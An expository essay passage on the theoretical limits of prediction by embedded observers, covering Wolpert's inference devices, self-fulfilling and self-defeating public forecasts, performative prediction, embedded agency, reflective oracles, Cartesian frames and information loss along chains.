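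Wolpert calls two devices *distinguishable* if their questions can be set independently, meaning that for every setup $x_1$ of the first and every setup $x_2$ of the second, at least one history contains both. No two distinguishable devices can infer each other's answers.

To prove this, suppose that they can. Bob, the first device, then has a setup $x_1$ for the question "does Alice answer yes?", and Alice, the second, has a setup $x_2$ for "does Bob answer no?". Since both setups guarantee correct answers,

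$$Y_1(u)=Y_2(u) \quad\text{whenever } X_1(u)=x_1,$$

$$Y_2(u)=-Y_1(u) \quad\text{whenever } X_2(u)=x_2.$$

Bob always gives the same answer as Alice, and Alice always gives the opposite of Bob's answer. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history includes both setups. In that history $Y_1 = Y_2 = -Y_1$, which is impossible for a number that is either $+1$ or $-1$.

This is the children's game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whenever the two questions come up together, exactly one of the devices is right, so if Bob is right 90% of the time, Alice is right 10% of the time. The theorem rules out perfect certainty for both, and it also means that any improvement for one in these cases is a loss for the other.

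One device can still infer the other. Suppose Bob always answers after Alice and can see her answer. He copies hers when asked whether she says yes and reverses it when asked whether she says no. Alice cannot do the same to him. In any group of devices whose setups are independent of one another, at most one can infer all the others.

The proof also depends on the condition of independence. Suppose two devices share a dial. In position 1 they always give the same answer, and in position 2 they always give opposite answers, but each can answer yes or no in either position. Each device then correctly answers "Does the other answer yes?" in position 1 and "Does the other answer no?" in position 2, so they infer each other perfectly. The proof fails here because it requires a history with one device in position 1 and the other in position 2, which is impossible with a shared dial.

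Wolpert also defines a stronger relation in which one device can reproduce the other's entire behaviour. For each setup of the second device, the first must be able to force that setup and answer correctly about the second device's resulting conclusion. No two devices can reproduce each other in this way, whether or not they are distinguishable.

### Are the unknowable quantities contrived?

One can accept all of these proofs and still doubt that they matter much. Laplace's intellect fails to predict a quantity defined as the negation of its own answer. People usually want to know things like tomorrow's rainfall or the velocity of a flock, which aren't defined in terms of their own predictions.

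Wolpert largely concedes the point, writing that the limitations are unavoidable but "often they are not relevant", since we usually care about particular quantities and not about every function of the universe's history. He also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device infers it. A starling's heading affects the flock's average velocity a little, directly and through its neighbours, but nothing makes the flock do the opposite of what the bird expects. The theorems give no reason to think that the bird cannot infer the flock's velocity.

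Elections are a harder case because voters can read forecasts. Even so, Northcott's *Opinion Polling and Election Predictions* describes polling as a rare predictive success in social science. He concludes that general metaphysical criteria were a poor guide to whether prediction would succeed, and that the method mattered more.

But an ordinary quantity can behave like a contrived one. Suppose a health agency announces every Monday whether the hospitals will run out of beds that week. If it says yes, people stay at home, infections fall and there are enough beds. If it says no, people go out and the beds run out. Whether the hospitals run out of beds is an ordinary macro-variable, but the outcome is now the opposite of the agency's answer. No amount of data will let the agency publish a correct yes or no. It could forecast correctly if it kept the forecast secret, as MacKay's silent scientist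 does, but a secret warning would do little to help the public.

How much Wolpert's theorems limit an observer therefore depends on how the macro-variable responds to the observer's answer, not on how complex the variable is. The theorems hardly limit the observer if the response is weak, but if the system responds to every possible answer by doing something else, the observer cannot be right.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

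People's reactions to a published forecast can make it wrong. Correcting the forecast for those reactions can fail too, and so can each further correction, because people react to the corrected forecast. In 1954, the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon and, separately, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can sometimes avoid this problem by finding a fixed point, which here means a forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it.

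Simon's example was an election. Suppose candidate A would get 55% of the vote if the published forecast were a tie. If the forecast puts her ahead, some of her supporters stay at home. When a forecast gives her the share $p$, her actual share is

$$R(p) = 0.55 - 0.2\,(p-0.5).$$

If the pollster publishes 55%, A gets 54%, and the forecast is one point too high. To find a forecast that comes true, the pollster sets $R(p)=p$:

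$$0.65 - 0.2p = p, \qquad p = \frac{0.65}{1.2} \approx 0.542.$$

If she publishes 54.2%, A gets 54.2%, so the forecast is correct even though it changed the result. Solving the equation gives this figure directly, without an endless series of corrections.

Every continuous reaction, meaning one in which a small enough change in the forecast never makes the result jump, has a fixed point. The difference $R(p)-p$ is at least zero at $p=0$, because no share of the vote is below zero, and at most zero at $p=1$, because no share is above one. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero at some $p$, where $R(p)=p$. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Simon and the other two authors used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalises this argument to more dimensions.

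Grunberg and Modigliani applied the idea to a commodity market. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, and a public forecast influences that expectation. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that they wrote the resulting price as a function of the publicly forecast price and showed that a correct forecast exists if the function is continuous and bounded. They concluded that the main difficulty in predicting society is making private predictions, which nobody in the system hears.

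### Why a yes or no can fail

The health agency could not publish a forecast that would come true because its only options were "yes" and "no". Its reaction function turns each answer into the other, so neither is a fixed point. If the agency instead published the expected number of patients, and people became gradually more cautious as that number rose, at least one number would prove correct if published.

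A forecast can also state probabilities. *Fixed points and free will* considers an agent who hears a prediction of its action before deciding what to do. If the agent always picks one definite action, every possible prediction may be wrong. Suppose instead that the forecaster announces a probability for each action, and the agent then chooses at random with probabilities that depend continuously on the announced ones. By Brouwer's theorem, at least one announcement will match the agent's actual probabilities.

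Without continuity, there may be no accurate forecast to announce. Suppose a stubborn agent orders tea whenever the announced probability of tea is below one half, and coffee otherwise. The true probability of tea then jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, the only announcement it could have matched. Reflective oracles, a construction for programs that reason about one another, avoid such jumps by allowing a random answer exactly at the threshold.

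The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert took up this weakness in 1982, objecting that Simon had no right to use continuous variables for an election. The number of voters is a whole number, and each either votes for A or doesn't, so their reaction changes in jumps and Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Aubert also denied that mathematics alone can establish a fact about society, even that something is possible. He considered the proof redundant as well, since correct election forecasts had already been published. The cosmologist Barrow repeated the objection about discrete choices in a letter to a newspaper in 1998. He saw it as the way to reconcile Simon with Popper and MacKay, who had argued that such predictions were impossible.

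*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) criticized Simon's proof on different grounds, arguing that it rests mainly on sociological assumptions about how people respond to predictions. It also objected to treating these responses as a marginal nuisance, because access to knowledge about society is a normal part of social life.

Simon replied to his critics in the same year and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). His theorem is easy to defend on the narrow point about whole numbers, because a useful forecast need not be exact. With ten million voters, rounding $R(p)$ to a whole number of votes changes A's share by at most one part in twenty million, so the pollster's forecast of 54.2% is as good as before.

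The theorem's conclusion would fail by a wide margin if a large number of voters all switched at the same published figure. Suppose A gets 45% if the forecast gives her at least half the vote, and 55% if it gives her less. Then every forecast is wrong by at least five points, however many voters there are. If each voter has a slightly different threshold, the result jumps by only one vote at a time, which hardly matters. So Aubert was right that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a count of voters, but the objection matters in practice only when many people switch at the same figure. Whether they do is an empirical question that mathematics cannot settle, and Aubert and the sociological critique seem right about this.

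### What the forecaster has to know

A correct forecast may exist that no one can find. To find it, the pollster needs to know the reaction function, including how many people will believe her. If only half as many voters respond as she assumed, the true reaction is $0.55-0.1(p-0.5)$, and the correct forecast is 54.5%, slightly above the 54.2% she published. Palacio-Vera considers these requirements so severe that public forecasters may never find the correct forecast. He also reports that Rothschild extended the analysis in 1964 to farm prices, where production responds with a delay. If the public forecast is perfect and certain stability conditions hold, the price swings less and less until it settles. If the forecast is imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium.

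*On the Predictability of Economic Events* (Jordan, 1980) studies the problem in a model of exchange between traders who face uncertain conditions. Under this uncertainty, the reassuring result for statistically correct forecasts no longer holds in general unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model gives one reason for more optimism. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be crowded, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. People revise their expectations after each error. If enough of them are hermits, the system returns to one equilibrium. A correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her.

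With only trackers, expectations are self-fulfilling. If depositors believe a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money, they all withdraw it, and if they believe a forecast that nobody will, nobody does. Either forecast would be correct if believed, so the forecaster helps to choose the outcome instead of discovering it, and being believed matters more than having good data. A correct public forecast may then exist even where no correct private forecast does.

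All of this is compatible with Wolpert's result. His device must guarantee a correct answer to any question, including one designed to defeat it. Simon's pollster chooses what to publish, and the fixed-point argument proves only that at least one possible statement will be true.

### When repeated refitting converges

A forecaster who doesn't know the reaction function can publish a forecast, see what happens, and use the result as the next forecast. In the election example, starting from 55%, this gives 54%, then 54.2%, then 54.16%, and soon settles at the fixed point. Each round shrinks the error to a fifth of its previous size. (This assumes that the election could be repeated under the same conditions.)

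Now suppose voters react six times as strongly, so $R(p) = 0.55-1.2(p-0.5)$. There is still a fixed point, at about 52.3%. But starting from 55%, the successive forecasts are 49%, 56.2%, 47.6% and 57.9%, each further from the fixed point than the last. A forecaster who knew the function could publish 52.3% and be right immediately, but one who learns only by refitting moves away from it.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this process in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. Their subject was machine-learning models that change the data on which their makers later retrain them. A bank's model may predict that a borrower will default, for example, and the bank may then charge a higher interest rate that makes default more likely, much as a new policy can change the behaviour its planners relied on. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution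 of data that results when the model is in use. Refitting picks the parameters that would have done best on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a data point $z$. A model is *performatively stable* if refitting leaves it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges to a single stable model if

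$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data and the parameters. The minimum curvature of the loss is $\gamma$, so a large $\gamma$ means a sharply defined best model. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If the condition fails, refitting may never settle. For the election forecast with half the squared error as the loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the reaction, so the condition holds for a strength of 0.2 and fails for 1.2.

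The requirement on curvature excludes most neural networks. In 2023, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel relaxed it by measuring how the data respond to a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so the loss has to be curved only as a function of the predictions. A year earlier, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj had extended the convergence results to populations whose data depend on earlier conditions as well as on the current model.

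A stable model does not always have the smallest error, as Perdomo and colleagues also pointed out. Suppose a bank fails with probability $0.1+0.6p$ when an agency announces a failure probability of $p$. Refitting converges to 25%, which is the true probability once the agency has announced it. The average squared error of that forecast, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, is about 0.19. If the agency announces 0% instead, the true probability is 10% and the error falls to 0.10. An agency that wanted the smallest error would therefore publish the false forecast, because it makes the bank more likely to survive and the outcome easier to predict.

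## Agents that are part of the world they model

The pollster and the health agency affect what they predict only through what they publish, so one can treat society as a function of the forecast. An embedded agent cannot be separated in this way from the world it is trying to model, because its memory, reasoning and decisions are all events in that world.

### Playing the game and living in it

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his mind the entire game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change.

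AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. At each step, it considers every computer program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far in response to its actions. It gives each program $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so a program that is ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward across these programs. AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is not computable itself, so no computer inside such an environment could run it.

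Emmy faces four complications that Alexei does not:

- She has no fixed input and output channels. Her world may contain a copy of her, or someone who has read her program and can predict her, so her decision can matter in places that her hands never touch.
- She is smaller than her world and cannot store an exact model of it.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself, so she has to judge whether a change to her own mind would help and whether it would alter her goals.
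- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything else. Parts can break, and a part that pursues a subgoal, such as making money, can work against the rest of her.

These overlap, since Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to change.

An agent that reasons about itself can get even a trivial choice wrong. Suppose an agent can take either five dollars or ten, wants as much money as possible, and knows its own program. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get $x$, and if I take the ten, I get $y$". The agent takes the five if it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant show that this agent takes the five if it searches for long enough.

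To see why, let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". If $P$ has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the five. $P$ is then true, because its first half is correct and its second half has a false condition, which makes an "if" statement true in logic. The agent can therefore prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true". By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove this can also prove $P$, so the agent finds a proof of $P$ and takes the five.

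This agent has full information about the world but goes wrong because it asks what would follow from an action that it can prove it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty, such as the chance of a hardware fault, often doesn't help. Occasional random actions do help if the agent can't predict when they will come, but the agent learns only what happens after an *unpredictable* action. For example, a security guard might get away with one random theft, but a good judge of character would never hire someone with a settled habit of stealing.

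### Fitting inside one's own head

There seems to be a very short proof that an agent is too small to hold an exact model of the world it is part of. As Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." An exact model of the world must include an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent and leave no room for anything else.

The obvious objection is that a program can contain its own source code. Here is an instruction in English that does the same:

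> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes it out again in full, including the quotation marks. The quoted words make up only about half of the text, but they specify all of it because the instruction uses them twice. Programmers call such a program a quine. Demski and Garrabrant use the same trick to give the agent in the five-and-ten problem access to its own program. They also accept that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial conditions. A short description can specify an enormous world, as with the cellular automata.

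The size argument works better for the agent's present state, which keeps changing, than for its program, which stays the same. Suppose an agent uses 60 of its 100 bits of memory for a model of itself. The model can take $2^{60}$ values, but the memory has $2^{100}$ possible states, so on average about a trillion states share each value. In a few states the model may happen to describe the entire memory exactly, as a quine does. But a self-model that has to be correct in *every* state can only track a macro-variable of the agent, such as how much free memory it has.

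A computer also cannot predict its own future by simulating itself step by step. Suppose it starts simulating the whole world at noon, itself included, to predict by half past twelve how things will be at one o'clock. Each step of the simulated computer takes the real one at least one step. By half past twelve, the real computer can therefore have simulated at most its own first half hour, and only if it spent no steps on the rest of the world. To predict its later state, it needs a shortcut, as when it can work out from its program that it will print "finished" at one o'clock whatever happens before then.

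An agent can hold a complete description of itself and its world, but it cannot in general work out all the consequences in time. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*, and it is a problem for the usual theory of learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted what happened. If the learner can't work out what a hypothesis predicts, it doesn't know how much to adjust that probability.

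### Where the agent ends

So far we have assumed that everyone can tell which part of the world is the agent. Fields (2016) questions this assumption in *Building the Observer into the System*. The paper starts from cyberneticist Ross Ashby's *black box*, a system that an observer can study only by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. The record must be finite, because storing each bit takes at least about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules of energy at body temperature.

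Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite record is enough to determine everything a black box can do. Suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and each of the first thousand presses has switched the lamp on or off. A simple switch would produce this record, but so would a switch with a counter that disables the lamp at press 1,001. For any finite record, there is always a possible larger machine that matches it so far and then does something different.

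Fields extends this to the boundary of the box. To establish that the box ends at its metal case, the engineer would have to show that nothing outside the case, such as her own heartbeat or the phase of the moon, affects any of its possible responses. By Moore's theorem, she cannot show this from a finite record. Fields concludes that if the observable world contains one black box, the entire observable world is a black box. An observer can assume that it contains separate objects and make useful predictions on that basis, but cannot be certain of their boundaries.

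This theorem is about boundaries between the things an observer looks at. For the boundary between the observer and everything else, Fields (2018), in *Decompositional equivalence*, relies on the separate principle that the fundamental interactions of physics stay the same however one divides the universe into an observer, a system of interest and an environment. In both classical and quantum physics, the total energy is a sum of terms for the parts and for their interactions. Redrawing a boundary moves terms from one group to another without changing the sum. A physicist may therefore count a woman's glasses, or even her retinas, as part of either the observer or her surroundings.

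If Fields is right, an observer cannot derive its own boundary from the laws of physics, because the laws don't specify one. This doesn't prove that no observer can find a sensible boundary for itself. A biologist, for example, can measure which molecules a cell membrane lets through and which it blocks. Fields rules out certainty about such boundaries, just as Moore's theorem rules out certainty about any conclusion drawn from a finite record. This seems a fairly mild limit on what observers can usefully know.

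### An automaton inside its world

Even if nature doesn't mark the agent's boundary, a theorist can draw one and see what follows, as Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) do in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. The big world hypothesis is that the world is always too big for an agent to learn a perfect, final way of behaving, so the agent does best to keep learning. Earlier researchers imposed this limit by capping the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted it to follow from the agent's place in the world.

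Their world is *computationally universal*, meaning that it can carry out any algorithm given a suitable starting state, and *uniformly local*, meaning that every site follows the same local rule, as in a cellular automaton. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton that is also computationally universal, since people have built a general-purpose computer out of its patterns.

The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite number of sites. Some of these hold its internal state, some its input, and some its output. One function computes the output from the input and internal state, and another computes the next internal state. A single update of the agent may take $k$ steps of the world, during which a border of surrounding sites can influence the agent's memory, as in a dependency cone.

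Lewandowski and colleagues then assume that this border is exactly the agent's input. Anything outside the memory that can affect it during an update must pass through the input, so the current input and internal state fully determine the next internal state. The rest of the world follows its own rule and responds to the agent's output, but the agent observes only the input sites. Its situation is therefore a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the standard model of a hidden state that changes in response to actions and can be only partly observed.

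The result depends heavily on that assumption, which gives the agent the well-defined input channel that Emmy lacks. If a moving pattern in the Game of Life could hit the agent's memory without crossing the input sites, the proof would fail. Partial observability doesn't prevent the agent from inferring a good deal about what it can't see, though there would be very little to infer in a world that was empty apart from the agent.

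A second limit comes from the agent's finite memory. An agent with ten binary memory cells has at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ internal states. If its input stays constant, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 updates and then repeat itself forever. More memory allows a longer cycle, but the world has no size limit, so some behaviour always remains out of the agent's reach. The agent also needs a certain number of sites to exist, and each of its steps may take many steps of the world. Its observations are therefore generally coarser and slower than the world's changes.

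To express what such an agent should do with its limited memory, Lewandowski and colleagues define *interactivity*. Let $b_{\text{past}}$ be the agent's inputs and outputs so far and $b_{\text{next}}$ those of the next $T$ steps. Then

$$I_T = K(b_{\text{next}}) - K(b_{\text{next}} \mid b_{\text{past}}),$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when it also has the past to work with. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple. One that tosses coins also scores close to zero, since its past is no help in describing its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex and yet predictable from experience. The highest possible score rises with the agent's capacity, and an agent whose internal state stops changing loses some of it.

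Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between this measure and the ability to adapt as a speculative "thesis". A machine that plays a tape of a million random bits over and over is an easy counterexample. Its next million bits are complex but easy to obtain from the last million, so its interactivity is about a million bits, although it has adapted to nothing. It meets the requirement of a changing internal state just by moving along the tape.

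No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the experiment uses prediction error instead. A predictor forecasts the agent's future actions, and the score is the error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the error of a copy that continues to learn. The agent therefore scores well when its actions are hard to predict without further learning but easy to predict with it. The experiment has no outside world, and the agent's only input is its own previous action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers.

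Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network as the agent. In a *deep linear* network, each layer only computes weighted sums of its inputs. A *ReLU* network also replaces negative values with zero between layers, which lets it compute far more kinds of function. The linear network maintained its score by producing a slowly changing wave. Extra width raised its score a little, and extra depth raised it a lot. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable pattern.

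The comparison shows that a more flexible network can be worse at sustained learning under this training method. The only thing to predict was the agent's own behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show how either network would perform in a world bigger than itself. The training method may also explain part of the gap. It looked ten steps ahead through networks of up to four layers, which is equivalent to training through up to 40 layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unstable. The predictor was linear in both cases, which may also have favoured the linear agent.

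### When the true world is not on the list

A Bayesian learner's predictions almost certainly converge to those of someone who knew the truth from the start, even if the world keeps changing, as long as the true world is among the learner's hypotheses and has a starting probability above zero. This condition is called *realizability* or, in game theory, having a *grain of truth*.

Without it, a learner can swing forever between near-certainty in two false hypotheses. Suppose the learner believes that a coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of three quarters, and each tail divides them by three. If the odds start even, they reach $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1, when there have been ten more heads than tails. A fair coin will eventually put tails ahead by ten, then heads again, and so on, so the odds keep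 reversing.

AIXI's list contains all computable environments and no others. AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not on the list. In such a world, AIXI will still predict almost as well as any computable predictor in the long run, but its predictions are not guaranteed to become correct.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing world to the list does not solve the problem. Suppose Ann and Ben play a repeated game. Each has a list of strategies that the other might be using and works out the best response to it. If Ann's response isn't on Ben's list, he can add it. This changes his beliefs and may change his own best response to one that isn't on Ann's list. If she adds it, her response may change in turn. They need a fixed point, which is a list that already contains the best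 responses of players who use it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct way to make AIXI part of the world it models. Their *joint AIXI* tries to predict its actions and percepts (observations and rewards) as a single sequence. Because joint AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses, Wyeth and Hutter can assume little about the actions it would take. They therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses its actions.

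Wyeth and Hutter then consider one of the simplest possible environments, in which the agent's action is 0 or 1 and the percept is a copy of the action. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match the action. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and judges hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts. Joint AIXI also gives weight to hypotheses that predict the actions well, even though these may predict percepts poorly.

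Some programs on the list stop producing output, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.6 to a 0 and 0.2 to a 1, for example, the remaining 0.2 is the probability of no further output. *Normalization* rescales the two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. Surprisingly, this small change is enough to make the predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Whether anything similar is true of random environments is an open question.

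The failure is limited because no program can compute the action sequence that causes it, and joint AIXI might never choose that sequence. Wyeth and Hutter therefore show that learning cannot be guaranteed for every action sequence, but leave open whether the agent would ever fail when choosing its own actions.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

A more thorough solution changes the list of hypotheses. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Such an oracle can answer these questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that consult the oracle itself. Those programs require a stronger oracle, programs that consult the stronger oracle require an even stronger one, and so on without end.

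A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $p$?" The oracle avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any probability other than one half would contradict the program's behavior. At one half, the oracle can say yes half the time, and the program then outputs 1 with probability one half.

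Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that such oracles exist as mathematical objects. If AIXI's list consists of programs with access to a reflective oracle, and AIXI can consult the oracle too, then the list includes worlds that contain other agents of this kind. This restores realizability, and the agents can come to predict one another correctly. The result doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem about inference devices, because the agents predict probabilities and don't guarantee yes-or-no answers. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a computer can approximate some reflective oracles with answers that eventually settle, although we may never know when they have settled.

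An agent of this kind still treats itself as separate from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by giving their agents hypotheses about entire universes. Each hypothetical universe generates both the agent's perceptions and its actions, so the agent is uncertain about its own behaviour and learns about it the same way it learns about everything else.

As a consequence, the agent's own choice becomes evidence about others. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability $q$ expects

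$$3q \text{ from cooperating and } q + 5(1-q) \text{ from refusing},$$

so it cooperates if $q$ is above $5/7$, or about 71%. Standard game theory recommends refusing, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's and refusing pays more whatever the other does. Philosophers have long disputed which reasoning is right. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential kind, on the grounds that a decision inside the universe is not an intervention from outside it. They also prove that a preference for short programs makes such agents expect some similarity between themselves and their surroundings, since a program for a universe with two similar agents has to spell out their common part only once.

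The same reasoning can trap an agent that believes any departure from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a universe with few rewards. The agent then never behaves differently, so it never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this sort make the policy look like the best one.

They also construct a new oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the agents' own averaged prediction. A reflective oracle may divide the probability of programs that never finish arbitrarily among the possible outputs, whereas the new oracle leaves that probability out. However, the new oracle requires all agents to start with the same prior beliefs and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

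These constructions deal with self-inclusion, where a predictor is part of what it predicts. They show that agents can, without contradiction, predict a world that contains other agents as powerful as they are. But they give every agent unlimited computing power, so they don't help with the case of an agent that is smaller than its world.

### Observing and controlling the same fact

In 2020, Garrabrant proposed *Cartesian frames*, which describe an agent without assuming that it has a natural boundary or built-in input and output channels. A frame is a table in which each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the resulting world. The same worlds can be arranged in different tables, depending on what one counts as the agent.

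Take an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella:

| | It rains | The sun shines |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | rain, umbrella | sun, umbrella |
| Never carry it | rain, no umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| Carry it only in rain | rain, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| Carry it only in sun | rain, no umbrella | sun, umbrella |

An agent *controls* a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another makes it false in every column. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella, thanks to the top two rows. It doesn't control the rain, because no row makes it rain in the right-hand column.

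The frame defines observation in terms of the agent's options, without reference to sensors. An agent *observes* a fact if it can make its behaviour depend on that fact in any way it likes. More exactly, for any two rows there must be a row that gives the same world as the first wherever the fact is true, and the same world as the second wherever it is false. To combine "always carry it" when it rains with "never carry it" when it doesn't, the agent needs the row "carry it only in rain". The table has a suitable row for every other pair, so the agent observes whether it rains. If we delete the bottom two rows, the agent has to decide before it can see the weather, and it no longer observes whether it rains.

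No agent can both observe and control the same fact, as long as the table has at least one column. Suppose an agent could. Because it controls the fact, it has a row "make it true" and a row "make it false". Because it observes the fact, it must also have a row that matches "make it false" wherever the fact is true and "make it true" wherever the fact is false. In any column of that row, if the fact is true, the world is the same as under "make it false", so the fact is false. If the fact is false, the world is the same as under "make it true", so the fact is true. Both cases are contradictory.

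A thermostat observes the temperature now and controls the temperature a few minutes later. These are different facts, so the thermostat is not a counterexample.

The proof works even if the agent has only partial control over the fact. It needs just one column in which one row makes the fact true and another makes it false, so an agent cannot observe, in this strict sense, any fact whose truth could ever depend on its own behaviour. For example, a starling cannot observe whether its flock's average velocity points left or right of north at a given moment, because its own velocity is part of the average and could occasionally determine the answer. The bird could still observe the average velocity of the others, or that of the whole flock a moment earlier. In a flock of 2,600, both are nearly the same as the whole flock's current average.

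## What information about the whole does reach a component

Information about distant birds reaches a starling mostly through the birds in between, so what it can learn about the flock depends on how well each bird copies the one before it.

### Loss along a chain

Suppose a message is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and passes along a line of components. Each link flips it with probability 0.1. After one link, the original and the copy share 0.53 bits. After two links, the copy is wrong 18% of the time and they share 0.32 bits. After $n$ links, the probability of a wrong copy is

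$$\frac{1-0.8^n}{2},$$

which for ten links is 44.6%. The last component in the line then has about 0.008 bits of information about the original, which is barely better than guessing.

A general theorem lies behind this, the *data-processing inequality*. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

To prove it, write the information that $Y$ and $Z$ together carry about $X$ in two ways:

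$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y\mid Z).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because $Z$ adds nothing once $Y$ is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ is at most $I(X;Y)$. For a component, $X$ could be the earlier state of some distant region, $Y$ everything that has reached the component's surroundings since, and $Z$ the component's state now. No amount of clever processing inside the component can recover what its surroundings have already lost. (If a starling also glimpses the far side of the flock directly, that glimpse belongs in $Y$.)

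The inequality sets an upper limit, but the rate of loss depends on how the components pass the message on. Suppose each component sends its bit eleven times over the same noisy link, and the next component takes the majority value. The majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000, so about 0.97 bits remain after ten links instead of 0.008.

### What survives a long chain

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), the researcher John Wentworth sums up his result with the slogan that information is completely lost over a long distance unless nearly every step conserves it nearly perfectly. The theorem is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line.

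The theorem concerns a sequence of messages $M_0, M_1, M_2, \dots$ in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Let

$$f_n(M_n) = P(M_0 \mid M_n)$$

be the probabilities that someone who sees only the $n$th message should assign to the possible originals. As $n$ grows, $f_n(M_n)$ settles down to a limit that further steps no longer change. The information about $M_0$ has to be finite at the start, and each message must be either discrete or have a probability density.

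By the data-processing inequality, the information that messages carry about $M_0$ never increases from one step to the next. It also cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Near that limit, each step loses almost no information, so the best guess about $M_0$ from one message is almost the same as the best guess from the next.

Suppose the message is two coins, each heads or tails at random, and each link turns over both coins together with probability 0.1. Whether the coins match never changes, but which way up they lie becomes as uncertain as the single bit was. The pair starts with two bits of information, has about 1.008 left after ten links, and approaches exactly one. Someone far down the line who sees two heads can be sure that the original coins matched, but has almost no idea whether they were heads or tails.

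Wentworth's physical example is a closed box of gas. Collisions soon scramble the positions and velocities of the molecules, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. An observer who knows an early state of the gas can therefore predict only these macro-variables of a much later state.

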